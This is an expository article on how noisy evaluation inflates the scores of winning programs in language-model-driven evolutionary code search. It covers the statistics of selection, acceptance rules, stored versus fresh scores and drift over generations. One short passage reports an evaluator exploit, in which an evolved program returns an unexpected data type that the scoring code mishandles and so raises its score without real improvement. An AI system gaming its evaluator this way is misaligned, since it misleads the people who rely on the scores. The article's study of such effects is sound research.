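# Measurement noise and the winner's curse in evolutionary code search

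## How evolutionary code search scores programs, and where chance enters

Evolutionary code search improves a computer program by trial and selection. A large language model writes variants of the program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best-scoring variants become the starting points for further ones. Researchers have evolved populations of programs for decades under the name genetic programming, using hand-written rules to alter and recombine code. In evolutionary code search, the language model replaces those rules.

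Google DeepMind's FunSearch established the modern form of evolutionary code search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch found new constructions in combinatorics and new rules for packing items into bins, using about a million samples from the language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve closed, and within days *OpenEvolve* (2025) announced an open-source version. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, another open system, is built to find good programs with far fewer tries (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*).

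All of these systems use scores to choose which programs to keep. Often a score is partly luck, because the machine happened to be running little else during the timing run or the test cases happened to suit the program. A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will therefore keep some that were only lucky. The winner's curse is the tendency of a candidate chosen for its high score to be worse than that score suggests.

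### One turn of the loop

The user supplies a starting program, which may be crude, and an evaluation function that takes a program and returns one or more numbers. Special comments in the source file mark the parts that the model may rewrite.

The system then draws a parent program from its database of earlier programs, usually with a few others as examples. It puts these programs and their scores in a prompt and asks the language model for an improvement. The model returns edits (in AlphaEvolve, blocks that each give the text to find and its replacement), and the system applies them to the parent to make a child. The evaluator runs the child, and the system adds the child and its score to the database. In Novikov and colleagues' six-line pseudocode for this cycle, the evaluator runs once for each child and never measures a program again. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm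 Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a typical run repeats the cycle hundreds to thousands of times.

The evaluator can be simple or elaborate. FunSearch runs each program on a set of inputs, combines the results by a rule such as the mean, and discards any program that crashes, exceeds its limits or returns something invalid. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three successive gates: a syntax and security check that does not run the program's core logic, functional tests, where the percentage passed counts towards a penalty, and a performance benchmark. The harness combines the results into a single number for the search to maximize. AlphaEvolve also offers an evaluation cascade, which saves compute by scoring every candidate with less demanding tests and running more demanding ones only on the few that do well. Novikov and colleagues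 consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating one candidate, and few people would measure every candidate twice when each evaluation takes that much compute.

The program database has a maximum size. When it is full, it ranks its programs by score or diversity and deletes some, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains. FunSearch also divides its programs among separate subpopulations, called islands. It periodically empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts them with copies of top programs from the remaining islands.

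Parts of the search are random by design. Parents are drawn at random, weighted by score, and the language model samples its edits, so two searches from the same start will produce different programs. For some problems, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran several searches and reported the best result. This randomness affects which programs are written, but it doesn't inflate their scores. Evaluator error can inflate a score, and the error lasts because the database stores that score. An inflated score then raises the program's odds of becoming a parent, appears in prompts as evidence of what works, and protects the program from deletion. In FunSearch, it can even save a weak island, since one high score is enough to keep an island out of the worse half.

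A program can also raise its score through an evaluator exploit, which is a different problem from luck. The program takes advantage of a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task any better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) gives an example from work with AlphaEvolve, in which a program returns an unexpected data type that the scoring code mishandles.

### One incumbent or a population

The simplest search keeps a single program, the incumbent. It compares each child with the incumbent once and replaces the incumbent if the child's measured score is higher. This rule is called greedy acceptance, and a search that uses it is called a hill-climber.

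FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve all keep a population instead. OpenEvolve's author, for one, used 60 programs on four islands for a geometry problem, then 70 on five when progress stalled. A program that is not the best still has some chance of producing the next improvement. How much chance is a setting, and one of the ShinkaEvolve rules makes the connection with hill-climbing exact. The system ranks the programs on an island by score, with rank 1 for the best, and draws program *i* as parent with probability

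*p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ *r*ⱼ^(−α)

where *r*ᵢ is the program's rank. With α at zero every program is equally likely. As α grows without limit the draw always falls on the top program, which is hill-climbing again. At α = 1, the rule that Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, use when they want to refine good solutions, the best of ten programs becomes the parent about 34 percent of the time and the worst about 3 percent.

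Some systems keep an archive of programs. AlphaEvolve's database borrows from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into cells by some feature (a property of the code, say, or a pattern of run times) and keeps only the best program in each cell. In CodeEvolve's version, a new program replaces the current holder of its cell if it scores higher. Such an archive keeps variety across cells, but acceptance within each cell is greedy, against a single incumbent. A program with a lucky score therefore takes over only one cell, though it may still get more than its share of descendants. In a hill-climber, the same program would be the ancestor of everything that follows until something beats it.

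### True fitness, measured score and three kinds of error

A program's true fitness is the score it would get on average over endless reruns and all relevant inputs. Nobody ever sees this number. The measured score is what the evaluator returned, and it equals true fitness plus error:

*y* = *f* + *r* + *s* + *c*

Here *y* is the measured score, *f* is the true fitness, and the other three terms are errors that differ in how they behave when the measurement is repeated.

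Rerun noise, *r*, changes when the same program runs again on the same inputs. For example, a sorting routine might take 101 milliseconds to sort a list on one run and 97 on the next.

Test-sample error, *s*, comes from scoring a program on a limited set of cases. It stays the same when the program is rerun and changes only when the cases change. Suppose a date parser gets one date in ten wrong and the test suite contains twenty dates drawn at random. The chance that it passes all twenty is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about one in eight. If it does pass, it will pass every rerun on those dates, so its perfect score will look reliable.

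Shared error, *c*, is the same for all measurements taken in the same session. If a machine runs hot one afternoon, every program timed on it that afternoon comes out a few percent slow. This hardly affects a comparison between two of those programs, because the error cancels in the difference. But it can substantially distort a comparison between a new child and an incumbent that was timed on a cool morning, and a search loop that stores scores and never remeasures them makes such comparisons all the time. A search that spreads its evaluations over several machines can have the same problem, because each machine has a different shared error.

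Real tasks mix the three kinds of error. One AlphaEvolve project aimed to speed up a matrix multiplication routine by choosing better sizes for the blocks it cuts the matrices into. The score was the routine's actual run time on Google's AI chips, over matrix shapes collected from users. Run times can vary from one execution to the next, which is rerun noise. The shapes are a sample of those that users will need, so the score can also have test-sample error. Novikov and colleagues kept half of the shapes out of the search to test the result. The state of the chips during a batch of timings would be a source of shared error.

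An experiment in ShinkaEvolve shows why rerun noise and test-sample error need separate names. Lange and colleagues evolved scaffolds, programs that organize several calls to a language model, to answer the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They ran each candidate three times on the full set. Averaging three runs reduces rerun noise, the variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce test-sample error, because every run uses the same 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. A scaffold that happens to suit those questions keeps its advantage however many times it is rerun, so checking for this error requires other questions. Lange and colleagues also tested the winning scaffold on the 2023 and 2025 competitions. The gains carried over but were smaller on the 2023 questions, which Lange and colleagues suspect were already in the model's training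 data.

In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) measured how large test-sample error can be compared with the improvements a search is looking for. They evolved part of a system that ranks hotels for travel searches and scored each candidate on a small set of queries, so that one evaluation took between 5 and 40 seconds. On their scale, where a perfect ranking scores 1, the 95 percent interval extended 0.007 to 0.009 to either side of a score. Removing a single component from an evolved program changed its score by 0.0005 to 0.008, usually by less than 0.005. Most of the differences the search was supposed to detect were therefore smaller than the error in its scores. Raising the number of scoring queries from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise, about as expected, since this kind of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, and the square root of 6,000/1,600 is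 1.9.

Even a carefully written evaluator can leave chance in the scores. Google Cloud's guide asks for a "deterministic execution pipeline", and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later AlphaEvolve paper, describes the evaluator as a deterministic piece of code. Determinism is enough for most of the mathematics in that paper. But Google Cloud also lists execution speed among the things to measure, and measured running time varies from run to run, so the score varies even when the formula is fixed. Determinism also doesn't remove test-sample error. The date parser's twenty tests are deterministic, but its score still depends on which twenty were chosen.

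### Tasks with exact scores

Some tasks have no measurement noise. A popular one is to pack 26 circles into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, then adds up the radii. The problem has only one case, so the score does not depend on which inputs were sampled, and it does not depend on running time either. The best score is therefore the true score of that packing, and any correct checker will give the same result.

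*OpenEvolve* reports a search on this task that climbed from a sum of about 1.87 to 2.18, then 2.32, and finally 2.634, against 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. The last gap is tiny. It is nevertheless a true difference between two packings, whereas a gap five times as wide between two of Patel and Patel's hotel rankers could easily be luck. (A checker that tolerates small overlaps would be faulty, but its fault would be an opening for exploits and would add no noise.)

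Cap sets, the combinatorial problem for which FunSearch is best known, can also be scored exactly. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three add up to zero modulo 3. FunSearch found one with 512 vectors in eight dimensions, and anyone can verify that score by checking the triples and counting the vectors. FunSearch also scored bin-packing rules on particular packing problems, but a rule's value depends on how well it does on other problems, so its score is only an estimate.

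These tasks can be scored exactly because the evaluator scores an object, the packing or the set of vectors, and the program that produces it can behave randomly without affecting that score's accuracy. AlphaEvolve's search for faster ways to multiply matrices combined an exact measure with a noisy one. Each evolved program looked for a multiplication scheme from several random starting points, and the evaluator recorded the fewest multiplications that any start reached and the share of starts that reached it. The first number is exact for the scheme found, and Novikov and colleagues rounded the scheme's entries to integers or half-integers to rule out numerical error. The share is an estimate from a few random starts and would change on a rerun with new ones. It guided the search, but the record of 48 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices does not depend on it.

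### Where the name comes from

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won nearly every tract it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, then realized it had overbid. Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, who worked on the company's bidding, published the explanation in 1971 in "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations". The term first appeared in that article, according to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine. Every company estimates what a tract is worth. Some estimates are too high and some too low, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Atlantic's remedy was to bid only about 30 percent of its estimate, depending on competition and uncertainty. A 1975 paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, modeled this effect mathematically and found that it held much more generally. A company's estimates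 can be right on average for all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the ones it wins.

The winner's curse can occur without rival bidders. J. Richard Harrison and James March made this point about decisions in general in "Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises" (1984). A manager who ranks projects by estimated value and picks the top one should expect disappointment, even if the estimates were unbiased before the choice. Code search is a decision of this kind, with one chooser and many estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave the effect its second name, showed that the expected disappointment can be substantial, and proposed Bayesian corrections to the estimates, which they called "disciplined skepticism". *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes an article its author co-wrote on much the same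 problem, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis and appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's.

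## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

Choosing by noisy scores favors lucky candidates, so the winner's score is too high on average. A simple model shows how large this error is and how much of the winner's apparent lead is real.

### A model of one selection

Suppose a search writes *K* variants of a program and measures each one once. Their true fitness is normally distributed around the batch average with standard deviation *s*. (From here on, *s* means this spread, not the test-sample error it stood for in the earlier sum.) Each measurement adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *e*. This includes any error that differs between candidates, whether rerun noise or test-sample error, but excludes shared error, which cancels when candidates are compared.

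The variance of the measured scores is *s*² + *e*². Reliability is the share of it that comes from real differences:

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With no noise, reliability is 1. If all the variants are equally good, it is 0, and the ranking is pure luck.

The model also needs the expected maximum, κ, which is how far the best of *K* random draws lies above the mean on average. If *F*(*v*) is the chance that one draw falls below *v*, the chance that all *K* do is *F*(*v*) to the power *K*, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. A draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) has a more than 99 percent chance of falling below 2.5, but the chance that 200 draws all do is only about 29 percent. For this distribution, κ is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.75 for 200.

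Since the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²), the winner's measured lead over the batch average is κ times that, on average. To find the real part of the lead, consider the best straight-line prediction of true fitness from measured score. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the measured score. The noise is unrelated to true fitness, so the covariance is just *s*², and the slope is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), which is the reliability. This gives three formulas:

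measured lead = κ √(*s*² + *e*²)

true lead = *h*² × measured lead = κ *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

bias = (1 − *h*²) × measured lead = κ *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same result for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. They note that the formula for the true lead is the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, long familiar in animal breeding. Suppose a farmer breeds from the cows that give the most milk. *S* is how far those cows' average yield exceeds the herd's, *R* is how far their daughters' average yield does, and *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation in yield that cows pass on. The daughters' yields fall back towards the herd's average because some of their mothers merely had a good year. In code search, the winner's true fitness takes the place of the daughters' yield.

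### An example with 200 variants

If 200 variants of one program have true speeds with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and they are timed with a noise of 3 percent, the reliability is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The measured speeds have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16 percent. The winner will look about 2.75 × 3.16 = 8.7 percent faster than the average variant, but it will really be only about 0.87 percent faster, with the other 7.8 percentage points due to timing noise.

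The winner's true lead averages 0.87 percent with a standard deviation of nearly 1 percent, so about 18 percent of the time the winner is actually slower than the average variant.

Trying more variants increases the winner's real speed, but slowly. The best of 16 would appear 5.6 percent faster when its real gain was 0.56 percent. Going from 16 variants to 200 takes more than twelve times as many evaluations and adds 0.3 percentage points of real speed and 2.8 points of bias. The real lead stays at one tenth of the measured lead however many variants the search tries.

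Noise also reduces the real gain. With perfect timing, the search would find a variant 2.75 percent faster than average. In this model, noise multiplies that lead by 0.32, the square root of the reliability, which leaves 0.87 percent. Researchers on genetic algorithms worked out this kind of loss long before language models wrote the variants. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg studied tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws a few candidates and keeps the best. Their model also uses the statistics of the highest draw, and it predicts how strongly a tournament of a given size selects at a given noise level. On a task that rewards a string for each 1 it contains, the model accurately predicted the speed of convergence over a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

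### Unbiased scores still disappoint

The formulas above assume normal distributions, but the bias exists without them. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler proved that when you choose the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates, that estimate is on average at least as high as the option's true value. This holds for any true values, even if the errors are unequal or correlated.

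The proof is short. Let *y* be a measured score and *f* a true fitness, let *w* be the candidate with the highest measured score, and let *b* be the candidate that is truly best. Then

*y*_w − *f*_w ≥ *y*_w − *f*_b ≥ *y*_b − *f*_b

The first inequality holds because no candidate's true fitness exceeds that of *b*. The second holds because no measured score exceeds that of *w*. Over many repetitions of the measurements, the right-hand side averages zero, because the scores are unbiased and the identity of *b* doesn't depend on them. So the left-hand side, the winner's overestimate, averages zero or more. We can't use the same reasoning to show that *w*'s measurement error averages zero, because the measurements determine which candidate *w* is.

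In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options have equal true values, and the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. With ten options, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler called equal values the worst case in a sense, since even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. If the three true values are instead one noise standard deviation apart, the excess falls to 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.21, and the chooser does so 92 percent of the time.

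The original article gave much smaller figures for options that differ, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the error to their simulation and published the right numbers in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The bias therefore fades much more slowly as the options grow more different than the article first suggested. An evaluator that picks the truly best of three programs nearly three times in four still overrates its choices by half a standard deviation on average.

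### An inflated report and a wrong choice

Noisy selection does two kinds of harm. It inflates the reported score of the program it picks, and it may pick the wrong program. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these harms for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the one that did best. They call the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its own true value the selective winner's curse. The global winner's curse is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the true value of the best version available. The difference between the two is regret, the value lost by not launching the best version:

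selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

In the example of 200 variants, the winner measures 8.7 percent faster than average but is really only 0.87 percent faster, so its score is too high by 7.8 percentage points. The fastest variant in the batch is about 2.75 percent faster than average, so picking the winner instead loses 1.9 percentage points of speedup. The search has only about a one in thirty chance of picking the truly fastest variant.

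One of the two harms can be large while the other is small. If all 200 variants were equally fast, the winner would still look 8.2 percent faster than average, but choosing it would lose no speed. The harms also need different remedies. If every score is equally noisy, shrinkage, which cuts all the measured leads by the same factor, makes the report accurate but leaves the order of the programs unchanged, so a better choice requires better measurements. Someone who only wants a fast program may not care that its reported speed is inflated, but someone deciding whether the gain justifies switching needs an accurate figure.

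### Luck's share grows as real differences shrink

Early in a search, variants tend to differ widely because some contain an important improvement and others break something. As a program gets better, large improvements become harder to find, and the remaining ones may each be a fraction of a percent, but the timing noise doesn't shrink. The table shows the results of the formulas for 200 variants and 3 percent noise at three sizes of real difference.

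| Spread of true speeds | Reliability | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.50 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 8.7% | 0.87% |
| 0.3% | 0.01 | 8.3% | 0.08% |

From the second row to the third, the true lead falls to less than a tenth of what it was, while the measured lead hardly changes. Someone watching only the winning score in each batch would see almost no sign that progress had stopped. Judging how reliable those scores are requires other information, such as repeated measurements that show how large the noise is.

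In Patel and Patel's hotel-ranking search, a candidate's rank depended more on which queries were sampled than on its code.

### Noisier programs win too often

So far every candidate has had the same amount of noise, but real programs differ in how noisy they are. A multithreaded program may have less regular run times than a single-threaded one, and a program that calls a language model may give more variable answers than one that follows fixed rules.

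Suppose one of the 200 variants has a timing noise of 6 percent and the rest have 3 percent. An ordinary variant has a 0.3 percent chance of measuring at least 8.7 percent faster than average. The noisier variant has a 7.6 percent chance, about 25 times as high, although it is no more likely to be truly fast. If it does measure 8.7 percent faster, its expected true lead is only 0.24 percent, because its reliability is 1/37 instead of 1/10. The noisier variant is also more likely to measure slowest, but this doesn't offset its advantage, because a search discards the slowest variant just as it discards one in the middle.

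How strongly a search favors noisy candidates depends on its selection rule. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, by Goschin, Littman and Ackley, compares rules in an idealized model with an infinite population. Proportional selection, which gives each candidate offspring in proportion to its score, optimizes expected fitness. Doubling a score yields twice the offspring, so lucky and unlucky scores cancel. Truncation selection, which keeps only a top fraction of the population, optimizes order statistics, which depend on where a candidate's scores fall when ranked. Under that rule, a candidate with a mediocre average can do well if it occasionally scores very high. Program databases that rank candidates and delete the lowest resemble truncation selection, and keeping only the best score is its most extreme form.

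### What acceptance adds

The formulas describe the best-scoring candidate in a batch, whether or not the search accepts it. Under greedy acceptance, the search accepts that candidate only if it also beats the incumbent's score. This filter adds its own bias, even when the batch has only one candidate.

Suppose a candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by *e*, where *e* is now the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison between the two. The error in the comparison averages zero over all trials, but the search accepts the candidate only when the error exceeds *e*. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens 16 percent of the time, and the errors in those trials average *e* × φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. This is about 1.53*e*, as Hu and Tang report. An accepted candidate of this kind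 therefore appears to improve on the incumbent by 0.53*e* on average, although it is worse by *e*.

The same calculation for other candidates gives the following results.

| True difference from incumbent | Chance of acceptance | Average error if accepted | Average measured gain if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| better by *e* | 84% | 0.29*e* | 1.29*e* |
| equal | 50% | 0.80*e* | 0.80*e* |
| worse by *e* | 16% | 1.53*e* | 0.53*e* |
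| worse by 2*e* | 2% | 2.37*e* | 0.37*e* |

The measured gain is positive in every row because the search accepts only positive measured gains. The worse a candidate is, the more luck it needs to be accepted, so the more its measured gain overstates its value. Bad candidates are rarely accepted, but they can still make up a large share of the accepted ones if the model proposes many of them. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites after the first were harmful.

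The size of a lead also depends on which program it is measured against. The 8.7 percent in the example is a lead over the average variant. If the 200 variants are on average 2 percent slower than the incumbent, the winner will appear to be about 6.7 percent faster than the incumbent when it is really about 1.1 percent slower, and the search would accept it almost every time.

### Independent errors, and a bound for other cases

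Errors are often not independent. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two equally good options. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chooser picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears.

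Candidates in a code search usually fall between these extremes. Variants of one parent share most of their code, and the search typically scores them on the same cases, so a case that suits one often suits the others. Hu and Tang found that 44 to 60 percent of the noise variance in a comparison with the incumbent was specific to the candidate, and the rest was common to all the candidates in the batch. Only the specific part helps one candidate beat another, so it is the part to use for *e* in the formula for the winner's bias. Using the total noise would overstate the bias.

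A more general bound holds without independence or equal noise, and for any set of true values. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, show that the winner's bias is at most

*e* √(2 ln *K*)

provided that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation *e* (the technical term is sub-Gaussian). Their argument is that the winner's overestimate is simply its own error, which can't exceed the largest error in the batch, and the expected size of that largest error has a known limit. For the 200 variants the bound is 9.8 percent, against an actual bias of 7.8. It is looser for small batches. With four candidates it is 1.67*e*, while the bias is never more than 1.03*e* in the normal model.

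Tian and colleagues used the bound to decide how many times to measure each candidate. They evolved harnesses, the code and prompts around a language model that let it carry out long tasks, and scored them on 48 travel-planning tasks. A single run of all the tasks had a noise of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 to 30 candidates, the winner's bias could therefore be as high as 0.05 to 0.06, more than the 0.035 they required before calling a difference real. Averaging four runs halved the bound to between 0.025 and 0.030. The bound covers only the noise between reruns and leaves out the error from testing on those particular 48 tasks. They checked for that error with 72 other tasks.

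### Heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. If the noise has a heavy tail, meaning such errors are more common, the share of the winner's lead that is real can be far smaller than the formula gives. Suppose that one timing in a thousand goes wrong and makes a program look twice as fast. About 18 percent of batches of 200 variants will contain at least one such timing. The winner in those batches is whichever program the fault happened to affect, and its expected true lead is roughly zero.

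The difference is greatest when a search selects for extremely high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if true value has no upper bound, and errors are independent of it and have sufficiently light tails, selecting for ever higher scores raises expected true value without limit. In the normal model, for example, the true lead is a fixed fraction of the measured lead, so the two grow together. With heavy-tailed errors the guarantee can fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the size of the error depends on the true value, and the expected true value of the selected candidates falls to zero, the lowest possible value, as the required score rises. Neither result applies directly to a timing search, because programs have a limited range of true speeds, but they show that a very high score can be strong evidence of quality under one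 kind of noise and almost no evidence under another.

Heavy tails in true fitness cause a different problem by making reliability look better than it is. Suppose that four of the 200 variants contain a blunder that makes them 20 percent slower. The spread of true speeds rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent, and the calculated reliability rises from 0.1 to about 0.5. But the four slow programs were never going to win, so nothing has changed among the other 196, and only about a tenth of the winner's lead over them is real. Hu and Tang met this problem in practice. The normal formula overstated reliability where occasional disastrous rewrites stretched the lower tail.

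## What noisy selection does to a search over many generations

Each selection in a search sets the standard for the next, so a lucky score can affect decisions long after it was measured. How it affects them depends on whether the loop compares each new candidate with the incumbent's original score or measures the incumbent again, a choice builders often make without noticing. AlphaEvolve's published loop evaluates each program only once, so it uses the original score.

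### Stored scores and fresh ones

Suppose the incumbent truly takes 100 milliseconds to run, timing noise has a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds, and the search timed the incumbent once, at 94 milliseconds. A single timing has only about a 2 percent chance of being that low. But a search that times thirty equally fast variants has an even chance of getting at least one reading that low, and it will keep the variant with the lowest reading.

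The language model now proposes a real improvement that takes 97 milliseconds. To beat the stored score, its measured time must fall below 94, one standard deviation below its true time, which happens about 16 percent of the time. If the search times the incumbent again, both measurements contain noise, their difference has a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.2 milliseconds, and the improvement wins about 76 percent of the time. The lucky stored score also blocks harmful changes. A change that slows the program to 102 milliseconds beats the stored score only 0.4 percent of the time, but it beats a fresh measurement of the incumbent 32 percent of the time.

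In general, let *g* be the number of milliseconds by which the candidate is truly faster than the incumbent, *b* the number by which the stored score flatters the incumbent, and σ the noise in one timing. The chance of acceptance is

stored score: Φ((*g* − *b*) / σ)

fresh measurement: Φ(*g* / (√2 σ))

where Φ is again the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. The table gives the results for several stored scores.

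| Score used for the 100 ms incumbent | 97 ms candidate accepted | 102 ms candidate accepted |
|---|---|---|
| stored, 94 ms | 16% | 0.4% |
| stored, 97 ms | 50% | 5% |
| stored, 100 ms | 84% | 25% |
| stored, 106 ms | 99.9% | 91% |
| measured again each time | 76% | 32% |

An accurate stored score is better than a fresh one for both candidates because it adds no noise. An unlucky stored score is soon replaced because almost any candidate can beat it, while a lucky one lasts, so under greedy acceptance the stored score tends to overstate the code's speed more over time. After 200 equally fast variants, the lowest reading would be about 91.7 milliseconds on average, and the improved 97-millisecond candidate would have only a 4 percent chance of being accepted against that score.

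An improvement that is accepted has also had a lucky measurement. When the 97-millisecond program beats the stored reading of 94, its own reading averages 92.4, so the search replaces an incumbent overrated by 6 milliseconds with one overrated by 4.6 on average.

### Errors that a rerun leaves in place

Measuring the incumbent again replaces its old rerun noise with new noise. It also deals with shared error if the search times the incumbent and the candidate in the same session.

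Test-sample error survives a rerun, so a loop with a fixed selection set behaves like one with a stored score, even if it reruns the incumbent every time. (Using one set of cases again and again causes other problems too.)

But candidates can inherit this kind of luck. The date parser that happened to pass all twenty of its tests will probably produce children that pass them too, since they share most of its code. The children then have the same advantage as the incumbent, so its lucky score holds them back less than a lucky timing would.

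Hu and Tang call the possible blocking effect lock-in. They looked for it in their loops, which use a fixed set of questions to select which rewritten instructions survive. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's, so if luck has already raised the incumbent's score, later accepted gains should be less inflated. With 16 questions, these later gains were overstated by an average of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 9.7 in a model based on fresh questions.

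It is less clear whether lock-in caused them to miss real improvements. In runs that also scored every candidate on 600 unseen questions, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61 percent in the first generation to 1.7 percent in generations 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the unseen questions fell only from 50 to 16 percent, which suggests that the loop rejected many good rewrites. But nearly all of those late gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the 600-question check, so they may not have been real. The share of candidates with larger gains on the unseen questions fell about as fast as the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set.

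### Drift towards worse programs

Fresh measurements remove the block, but they also let more harmful changes through. The damage depends on how many harmful changes the model proposes. Suppose that one proposal in ten makes the program 3 milliseconds faster than the incumbent and the other nine make it 2 milliseconds slower. For every ten proposals, a loop that measures the incumbent afresh will accept on average 0.76 helpful changes and 2.9 harmful ones, making the program 3.5 milliseconds slower. A loop that compares proposals with the stored score of 94 would at first accept 0.16 helpful changes and 0.03 harmful ones per ten proposals, making the program 0.4 milliseconds faster.

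If half the proposals are helpful, the program gets faster by an average of 0.8 milliseconds per proposal with fresh measurements, compared with 0.2 with the lucky stored score. In this example, the loop with fresh measurements starts to make the program slower on average once there are more than about 3.6 harmful proposals for each helpful one.

Hu and Tang consider the extreme case in which every proposal is equally harmful and the loop scores each generation on a fresh selection set. They prove that each generation lowers quality on average by the size of the harm times the chance of acceptance, even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. The chance of acceptance rises with the number of candidates per generation and falls as the selection set grows.

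In the timing example, if every proposal is 2 milliseconds slower than the incumbent and the loop tries one per generation, it will accept about 16 of them in 50 generations, and the program will slow from 100 to about 132 milliseconds. Each accepted change will appear to save 2.75 milliseconds on average, so the gains in the log will add up to about 44 milliseconds even though the program has slowed. With four proposals per generation, the chance of accepting one rises from 32 to 61 percent, and the program slows almost twice as fast. Fresh timings of the incumbent would reveal the slowdown, because they would rise steadily.

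In a real search, this decline would eventually slow, because improvements become easier to find as a program gets worse. Quality should level off where the accepted gains and losses balance.

Hu and Tang's data contain some evidence of drift. They replayed single decisions using 16 fresh questions each time. Greedy acceptance changed the instructions in 44 percent of the decisions, and 58 percent of those changes were harmful. The average decision lowered accuracy on unseen questions by 0.47 points, but when they used 128 questions, it raised accuracy by 0.50 points.

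They also compared whole runs on a task of classifying questions by answer type, with 64 questions in the selection set. Loops that drew new questions every generation accepted 33 changes in total, of which 39 percent were harmful. Loops that kept the same questions accepted 16, of which 25 percent were harmful, and gained more on unseen questions, 21.3 points against 14.4. This fits the theory, but it comes from a single setting with three runs of each kind. The loops with new questions also had fewer valid candidates to choose from, and the difference in the share of harmful changes could easily be chance.

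### Lucky programs as parents and examples

In a hill-climber, a lucky score does harm by blocking replacements. In an archive, it also distorts which programs are chosen as parents of new ones. With ten programs and the ranking rule described earlier at α = 1, the program that is truly fifth-best should become the parent about 7 percent of the time. If a lucky score ranks it first, it becomes the parent 34 percent of the time until another program scores higher.

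Luck inflates scores across the whole archive, too. Suppose a database keeps the fastest 60 of 1,000 variants, with the same 1 percent spread of true speeds and 3 percent timing noise as in the earlier example. The 60 programs will look 6.3 percent faster than the average variant but will really be about 0.6 percent faster. When they appear in prompts as successful programs, the language model may copy features that had nothing to do with the high scores.

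The scores can also make harmless edits look bad. If the model edits one of these 60 programs without affecting its speed, the child inherits the parent's true speed but not its lucky timing, so on average it appears about 5.7 percent slower than its parent. A later prompt that shows both programs with their scores would give the model a reason to avoid that edit.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports a search in which this kind of luck decided which designs survived. The search evolved pipelines of small language models that write code. It scored each design once, on 25 problems per generation, so one lucky problem raised a score by 4 percentage points. When the researchers averaged five runs instead, scores fell by 5 to 7 percent in the main configurations, and the best design came from a different search run than the one with the highest score during the search. The drop shows how much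 luck had raised the reported designs' scores. Finding out how much better the search would have gone with less lucky parents would require a second search with more accurate scores.

An archive also offers some protection, because a program with a lucky score takes only one place in it. If the search accepts a harmful change, the better predecessor is often still in the archive, whereas a hill-climber would have discarded it.

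### What the theory of evolutionary algorithms established

An early question was how to divide a fixed amount of effort between measuring each candidate accurately and trying more candidates. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, showed that less accurate evaluations sometimes make the search more efficient, supporting their analysis with a case study on aligning digital images.

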